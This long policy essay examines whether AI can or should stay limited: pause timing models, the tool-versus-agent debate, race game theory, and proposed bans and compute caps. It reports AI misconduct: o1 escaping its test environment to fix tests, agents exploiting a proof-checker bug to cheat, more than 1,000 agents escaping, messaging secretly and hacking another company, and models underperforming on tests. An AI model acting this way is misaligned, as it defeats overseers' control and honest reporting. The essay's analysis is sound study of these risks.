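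The reverse error is to lift the limit on schedule even though research has gone badly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a rule that could avoid both errors. In its model, people learn about a technology partly by using it more widely and partly by letting time pass, but they can't reverse its spread. A regulator caps how far a company may go in each period and raises the cap when the evidence is good enough.

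Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to everyone else. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon, provided the number of technology levels is finite. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit. It supports a limit that depends on evidence over one that lasts a fixed number of years, but it doesn't establish how fast AI should advance.

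### When does a pause reduce the risk?

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5% to 10%.

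Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in the world from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops the second but not the first. It reduces the total risk if

$$mA>w$$

where m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the current model. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of research removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. By month 16 the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that an ordinary month's pause does more harm than good.

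In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, but the two authors make different assumptions about learning. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons still apply to stronger models. If stronger models instead make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to pause is about month 9, which cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. In this example, pausing at the wrong time raises the risk much less than not pausing at all.

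Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling of just under 5% and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In the plan that does this most reliably, the laboratory spends a year entirely on safety and then develops AI at the original pace. Because computing power doubles every six months, capability research then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

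This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed in the scenario. At that level, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. Customers receive no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator can't yet tell which case applies.

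Slowing down can increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, giving capability research a smaller share of computing power only makes the world spend longer with dangerous models, which raises the risk by about 5 percentage points. Forcing researchers to use 21-month-old models raises it by about 17 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. A good pause therefore starts before the models become very dangerous and puts the spare computing power into safety research.

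The scenario assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If the danger continued after that, knowledge gained late would protect people for longer, and a late pause would be more useful.

### Whose interests count?

People who agree about every risk can still disagree about how long to wait, because they may disagree about whose lives to count. If only people now alive count, the main reason not to wait is that some will die whose deaths superintelligence might have prevented. Someone who counts all future people can almost ignore the delay itself, and worries mainly that another catastrophe will end civilisation before superintelligence is built.

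The table applies the same reasoning to both, assuming that the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that the yearly chance of another existential catastrophe is again 0.2%.

| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person with 10 years left to live | 10% chance of death | 48% | 4 months |
| Everyone now alive, with 40 years left on average | 2.5% chance of death | 19% | 9 years |
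| Only a person with 60 years left to live | 1.7% chance of death | 13% | 13 years |
| All future people | 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe | 1.9% | 31 years |

People who count all future generations should therefore be willing to wait much longer than those who count only the living, but they have even more reason to reject a permanent limit. They should be willing to wait even longer if the yearly risk of other catastrophes is lower. If that risk were as high as 2.5%, they would want to launch superintelligence about as early as the average person alive today would.

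People who put suffering first worry most about near misses, but limited AI isn't necessarily better by their standard, because wars, diseases and factory farms could continue under it for centuries. Suppose lasting limited AI leaves 2 units of suffering, a good superintelligence leaves 1, and a near miss causes 100. With the original chances, attempting superintelligence causes an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.8 units, so limited AI is better. If only one failure in a hundred is a near miss, instead of one in ten, the average falls to 1 and the attempt is better.

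If only suffering counted, extinction would also be the best outcome, because it scores 0, and many people take this as a reason to give weight to other things. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some suffering-focused views oppose settling other star systems under any arrangement, because a vast civilisation could contain vast suffering even if most of its members were happy. Someone who holds such a view might accept a superintelligence that cured diseases on Earth but want a permanent limit on its expansion into space.

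## Would limited AI stay limited under competition?

Waiting for safer AI helps only if AI stays limited in the meantime, and competition gives people reasons to remove the limits. A company might earn more from an AI that acts on its own, and a government might fear that a rival will build a superintelligence first.

### The proposal to build tools

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, started a long argument about this in May 2012. He had been reviewing the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that were good for people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of such an agent turning out disastrously at over 90%, even if a hundred brilliant and experienced people had checked the design.

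Karnofsky preferred tool AI, such as Google Maps. It scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first work out which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the action and its likely results to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build a tool without building an agent.

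Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that explaining an AI's reasoning was much harder than it sounded. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could check by hand that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could ask for plans that people understand, but the AI would then choose its explanations partly for their effect on the reader, and the most effective explanation might not be true.

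Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because asking a person would be more trouble than the answer was worth.

Karnofsky had already considered the objection that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents. But by 2016 he was less confident in tools. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make a good agent easier to build than a good tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach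 had some potential.

### Why agents might win

Even if tools were as easy to build as agents, customers might not want them. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent advice about the route.

Having a person approve each action also slows the system down, and this matters more as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which the AI works for nine and a person spends one checking the result. An AI ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 hours, and one a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.09 hours, 92% of which is the person's check. As long as that check takes an hour, no improvement in the AI can make the job more than ten times faster than it was at first. With the AI a hundred times faster, removing the person would make the job more than a hundred times faster than it was at first.

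People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a material fails. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests, but one that chooses each temperature can start at 500, halve the remaining range with every test, and finish in ten. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but became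 superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game had contained.

Some AI researchers doubt that this advantage matters so much. They think a large model gets most of its intelligence from predicting a fixed body of data, and that developers can add a thin layer of agency when they need it. This described the language models of 2023 quite well, but the objection is weaker now. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often based on reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. Those stages still start from a model that learned by prediction, so neither side has been proved entirely right.

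Agents could also spread without anyone deciding they should. Suppose companies that use agents have 10% of a market and grow by 30% a year, while companies that insist on tools have the rest and grow by 10%. The companies with agents will have 37% of the market after ten years and 76% after twenty, even if no company changes its policy. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar process among states, in which those that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to expand and the others tend to lose influence.

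### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Grey and Segerie could still describe AI systems as tools that answered one prompt at a time and kept no goals between conversations. They expected economic pressure to change this. Companies were already selling coding agents, and a year later the best agents could work for days on a codebase or a mathematical problem.

These examples show that the best systems have become agents, as Gwern predicted. They don't show how much work people delegate, because there could be a few spectacular projects even if millions of people only ask a chatbot questions.

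Companies are deliberately turning AI tools into agents because customers want them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, even if its developers would prefer a docile tool. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. One incident doesn't establish a general tendency, but it suggests that a system sold as a tool may still act like an agent.

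The pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest where speed matters. Grey and Segerie report that an AI consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Armed forces also want drones that keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators. A person who still approves each target may have only seconds to check the computer's suggestion and tends to trust it. In other systems, people are still involved but make far fewer of the decisions. Israel's Lavender system scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which someone could become a target.

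Some developers now use agents to check other agents, partly because human feedback is slow and expensive. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Other agents then denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The researchers thought these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in a human. The whistleblowing is encouraging, but the experiment also shows that agents can teach one another to cheat before people notice.

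Human approval has lasted better in medicine. In the Swedish breast cancer trial, a radiologist still read every X-ray. Drugs that AI helps design still go through human trials. Approval adds little delay in these cases because another step is slow. For example, a doctor might spend an afternoon reviewing the plan for a trial that takes six years.

Narrow tools such as AlphaFold have also survived where a task is well defined and a specialized system does it best. General agents now run some of these tools.

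Gwern acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. The record so far fits this qualified prediction. Companies adopt agents quickly unless a law, a risk of serious harm or a slow physical process makes human approval worthwhile. A limit on autonomy is therefore unlikely to last if it relies on customers preferring tools.

### Could limited AI stop someone else's superintelligence?

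Even if one careful company resists this pressure and builds only limited AI, a less careful company can still build a superintelligence that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky made this objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that someone has to carry out a "pivotal act", which *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* defines as a difficult action that greatly reduces existential risk. A hypothetical example is disabling every large cluster of AI chips in the world so that nobody could train a dangerous system. In his view, any AI strong enough to do this is also strong enough to cause the catastrophe itself. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the argument in *On AGI Ruin*: every known pivotal act that would stop others from building powerful AGI itself requires a powerful AGI.

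If Yudkowsky is right, limited AI postpones the danger only briefly. In Mowshowitz's summary, the leading group has about two years before others can match it.

One critic thinks Yudkowsky is too confident, since it is hard to prove that no weak system could carry out a pivotal act. Another doubts that a company could carry one out at all, because doing so would reveal that it had AGI and the nearest government would seize the AI. But if a government could seize the most powerful AI in the world from its developer, it could presumably have stopped the developer from building it.

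The best reply to Yudkowsky is that limited AI doesn't have to stop dangerous projects itself. Governments already have courts, police and armies, and they could forbid such projects at home and make agreements with one another about projects abroad. Karnofsky said something close to this in 2012 about security measures. This reply makes the safety of limited AI depend on politics instead of on the AI.

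Sceptics answer that such an agreement is a fantasy. One challenged its supporters to start with a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Banning that should be far easier than stopping AI, since fewer people profit from the research. The comparison is a fair warning about politics, but a government that doesn't fear a rival's virus research might still fear a rival's superintelligence.

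### When would states choose to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether states would keep racing to build superintelligence depends on how much they fear losing control of it. This challenges what many people think, which is that states would never stop because each would do better by racing whatever the others did.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A state that pauses puts safety first. It can still build a superintelligence later, and the model assumes that this would be completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs each state C. The expected payoff to state *i* against state *j* is

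$$P_{\text{win}}\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C]+P_{\text{lose}}\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C]$$

where s is the chance that the winner's AI is safe, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and W is 1, so losing is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time when the model's technological uncertainty (σ) is set to 0.1. The first table shows the payoffs when C is 1, which means that losing is midway in value between winning and a catastrophe.

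| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.50 | A gets 0.06, B gets 0.57 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.57, B gets 0.06 | A gets 0.28, B gets 0.28 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that pessimists have in mind.

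If C is 10, self-interest points the other way.

| C = 10 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.50 | A gets −1.04, B gets −0.53 |
| **A races** | A gets −0.53, B gets −1.04 | A gets −1.08, B gets −1.08 |

A now does better by pausing, whatever B does. Even if B races, A joining the race would only make a reckless winner more likely. Neither state needs to trust the other or care about anyone else's citizens.

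In general, two equal states will both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does, so a race and a pause are both stable. If C is 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to do the same. If C is 5, 20% is enough. A treaty with inspections would be most useful in this range, because it could turn a race into a pause without changing what either state wants.

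The thresholds also depend on the prize for winning and on how predictable the race is.

| Setting | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), fairly predictable race (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some of the benefit (W = 0.7), fairly predictable race | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable race (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

States could therefore make a pause more likely by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. Uncertainty also makes a pause more likely, because it reduces the advantage a state gains by cutting corners.

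A large gap between the states can produce a different problem. Suppose one is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2. The leader does best by pausing whatever the other state does, since it will probably win anyway. The other state does best by racing, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's pause therefore doesn't stop the other state from racing. This case should most worry anyone who wants a single country to limit its AI and hope that others follow.

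The model shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but it doesn't predict what real governments will do, because that depends on what they believe. If a government put the risk of catastrophe at 1% instead of 15%, but expected the same advantage from racing, it would race against a paused rival unless C was above about 38. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes. In one poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But public opinion doesn't always become policy, and President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

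The assumption that a pause removes all the danger favours pausing, as do other simplifications. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a joint pause harder, and they acknowledge that politicians facing an election may not act in their country's long-term interest.

Some competitors may not want to stop even if everyone else did. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, which sells agents, told Robert Wiblin that he rejects the idea that all AI developers wish they could slow down and race only because others do. If he is right, reassuring developers about their rivals wouldn't be enough, and governments would have to compel some of them to stop.

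### How much time does a lead give?

Limits are easiest to apply to closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the law changes. A limit that covers only closed models therefore works only until open models catch up.

Suppose the best open models are six months behind the best closed ones. If the companies with closed models all stopped today, open models would catch up in about six months and could then go further. Six months is half the length of the year-long pause in Gan's basic scenario, and far less than the nine years that people now alive should wait under one set of Bostrom's assumptions. Open developers might take longer, since they learn a good deal from the leaders and would have nobody to copy, but they would have no reason to stop.

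Falling training costs make the problem worse. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, and better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of three to six. Together, these gains cut the cost of training such a model by a factor of 4.5 to 9 each year. The table applies those rates to a model that costs $1 billion to train today.

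| Years from now | Cost if training gets 4.5 times cheaper each year | Cost if it gets 9 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $222 million | $111 million |
| 2 | $49 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $1.4 million |
| 4 | $2.4 million | $150,000 |

The decline would probably slow if governments also restricted chips or research, because these rates come from a decade of rapidly growing investment. Even so, a limit that covers a handful of companies at first might have to cover hundreds of organisations within three years.

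Even a short lead for closed models over open ones gives defenders some time to repair their software before attackers have a similar model. A limit on closed models alone would erase that lead as open models improved, which could make cyberattacks more dangerous within months, even while it delayed superintelligence.

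## Could governments set and enforce a limit?

If customers won't keep AI limited and careful companies can't hold back careless ones, any lasting limit probably has to come from governments. They would have to define what they forbid, find out who is doing it, and stop them.

### Where the proposals draw the line

The Statement on Superintelligence, a petition from October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want nobody to develop it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted these words in a March draft bill about data centres. The petition does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

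Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more detailed bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

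In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposed caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He also wanted developers to be strictly liable for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he also demanded licences before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

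Liability alone would be a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that does $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is only $14 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Licences apply before the harm occurs, which is a good reason to combine them with liability.

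Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed looser limits in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compared advanced AI to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. But the company could still build the model and use it internally, where it could escape or help to build its successor.

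Amodei's later proposals also cover development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some control over how fast the most advanced AI improves. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

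| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would allow development to continue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | A petition without legal force |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI, temporarily | For advanced AI, a charter under the new department's rules; for superintelligence, only a new law | Introduced but not passed |
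| Aguirre's plan | Systems above the compute caps, and recursive self-improvement | Proof of safety and an international decision to raise the caps | No government has adopted it |
| Amodei's June plan | Releasing a model that fails safety tests | Passing the tests | A proposal to Congress |
| Amodei's November plan | Improving AI too quickly, especially through AI that builds AI | Staying within the speed limits | An outline, parts of which Anthropic follows voluntarily |

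### Why the line is hard to define

The bill's sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later definition requires a system to exceed human performance, rather than just match it, and to do so in most domains.

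Such wording can determine whether an AI is banned. Suppose regulators test an AI on 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult on 80 of them and the best experts on 40. It would probably be banned under the September 3 definition. Under the later one, it would be banned if "human" means the average adult, but allowed if "human" means the best expert. Yet it would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, because it does not beat the best experts on most of the tasks.

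Regulators would also have to choose the tasks. Today's models would look much closer to the limit if half the tasks involved programming than if half involved running a household. Developers who wanted to stay within the law would have a reason to make their models perform badly on the official tests. The models might also get better as soon as someone gave them new tools or let them run longer on each task.

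Nobody can safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some abilities that the bill treats as "precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. A poker program that bluffs also deceives humans, so regulators would have to distinguish harmless deception from the dangerous kind.

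Amodei's June plan tests for particular dangers, so it doesn't have to define superintelligence. It still needs a standard for how much danger is too much, and a model could pass all four tests but be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.

### The argument over a permanent ban

Supporters of the bill argue that companies have already shown they can't control what they build. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging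 Face, another AI company, to find the answers to their assignment.

Sanders and Casar also point to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. They argue that none of the companies has done much to keep those promises. Casar says that no other industry gets to set rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

Some of the companies' employees support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

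The July incident is better evidence for the temporary pause than for the permanent ban. The agents were not superintelligent, so a ban only on superintelligence would not have prevented it. The incident does show that a leading company can lose track of its systems for days, which would be far more dangerous if those systems were much more capable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency since 2023, but he opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He could accept a pause, even one of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thinks that the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against humans, that authoritarians could manipulate vague rules, and that the bill neglects the harm AI is doing now.

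Marcus wrote this on 3 September, before the full text came out. The narrower definition partly addresses his complaint about breadth, but the ban is still permanent. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, though the ban would apply in the United States whether or not other countries followed.

Marcus prefers wording by Aguirre that would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems well below the most advanced ones in programming, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee those systems. This would give companies a reason to invest in safety, because success would earn them permission to proceed. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, even a company that solved alignment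 completely would need Congress to change the law before it could proceed.

An authority that can permit companies to build superintelligence can do so too early. The companies would have enormous sums at stake and would know more about their systems than the officials judging them. Congress is slower than such an authority to respond to good evidence, but also slower to accept a single company's assurances. That slowness is a partial advantage if a premature launch would be irreversible, though it is a serious disadvantage if people have learned to build superintelligence safely.

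Amodei has critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic, while Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports safety experts' warnings that they would still allow dangerous progress. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics suggest that Anthropic's warnings may be a business strategy, since it keeps racing to build the systems it warns about. However, Anthropic has made some sacrifice for its position by delaying training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

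### How a compute cap weakens

A cap on computing power avoids most of the trouble with definitions, because engineers can count operations much more easily than they can measure intelligence. But better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations allows training that would originally have taken

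$$C\times g^{t}$$

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that *g* is about 6. The table applies this estimate to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training.

| Years after the cap begins | Original training that 10²⁵ operations can now match | Operations now needed to match the original 10²⁵ | Chips needed to do that in 30 days |
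|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 270 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² | 45 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 7 |

After about two and a half years, a cap of 10²⁵ would be as permissive as a cap of 10²⁷ was at the start. At Genewein and colleagues' lower estimate, that efficiency triples each year, this would take a little over four years.

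The problem is already serious. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most advanced of their time. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed all of those models, since each used less than a tenth of that amount. The bill's threshold might have caught many of them, but we can't tell from Kaplan's figure how many were above 10²⁵.

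To hold abilities constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level every year. It would also need to know how fast efficiency was improving, which the companies know better than anyone else. Outsiders have overestimated Claude's training, which suggests that they would struggle to check the rate themselves.

A cap might also slow improvements in efficiency. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The table, which assumes that progress continues at its current pace, may therefore be too pessimistic about a strict cap. However, researchers could still run many small experiments under the cap.

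The computing power used to run AI systems matters as well as the power used to train them. A cap on training would not have limited how many agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem or for how long. Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses this for any one system, but a developer might divide the work among several systems that each stayed below the cap.

### What the public and governments want

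Polls suggest that Americans want more AI regulation, although the results depend on the question. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 55% thought AI would do more harm than good. Someone who worries only about jobs or fake videos could give both answers without wanting any limit on superintelligence.

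Roussel and colleagues cite a more relevant poll, in which 64% wanted superintelligence to wait until it was demonstrably safe. But that condition makes the position easy to accept. Even Amodei, who rejects a pause, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. We can learn little from the result about how many people would support a ban if it meant slower medical progress or if China didn't join.

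President Trump opposes binding limits. According to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". A week later, six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact has four layers of controls and auditing but mentions future laws only vaguely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no penalty.

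Congress may become more interested in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Even some AI safety campaigners have not endorsed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credits Sanders and Casar with confronting the problem but wants "a more measured approach".

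China's leaders have lately sounded more worried about losing control of AI. In November, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement was an offer to stop AI development. China and the United States have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them manage an accident but doesn't restrict what either country builds.

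Other governments have asked for more. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". The 22 are only about a ninth of the UN's members, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Countries without leading developers still have some influence because, as Aguirre suggests, they can bar unsafe companies from selling to their citizens. That would cost the companies revenue, but it would not stop a government from building a superintelligence for its own use.

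### Would enforcement need too much power?

To enforce a limit, a government would have to know what happens inside private companies and be able to stop it. Under the Sanders–Casar plan, one agency would monitor AI systems at every stage, decide who could build them and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

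A government could abuse these powers. The sponsors' September 3 definition covered AI capable of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and an administration that confused criticism with subversion might apply that definition to a model that helped its opponents. It could also refuse charters to companies it disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". If the government exempted its own armed forces, the ban could leave the government as the only organisation in the country free to build a superintelligence.

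Amodei's June plan lists four dangers and would let the government block models only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Several private organisations would be allowed to do the testing, under government inspection, so that no single office controlled all the evidence. Courts could review the decisions. These safeguards seem sensible, but they depend on the government obeying the courts.

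Placing evaluators inside AI companies need not give a government much power. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have nearly the same access as employees, so they could notice a dangerous experiment or a model's unreported escape before the model is released. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. But they can only watch companies that let them in, so they would not find a secret project.

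Inspectors could search for secret projects by looking for the hardware. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations in a month takes nearly 10,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts, enough for a small town. A building that uses this much power is hard to hide. Only a few companies make the chips, so governments could record who buys them. Inspectors could then check how a data centre uses its chips without reading anyone's messages or looking at ordinary people's computers.

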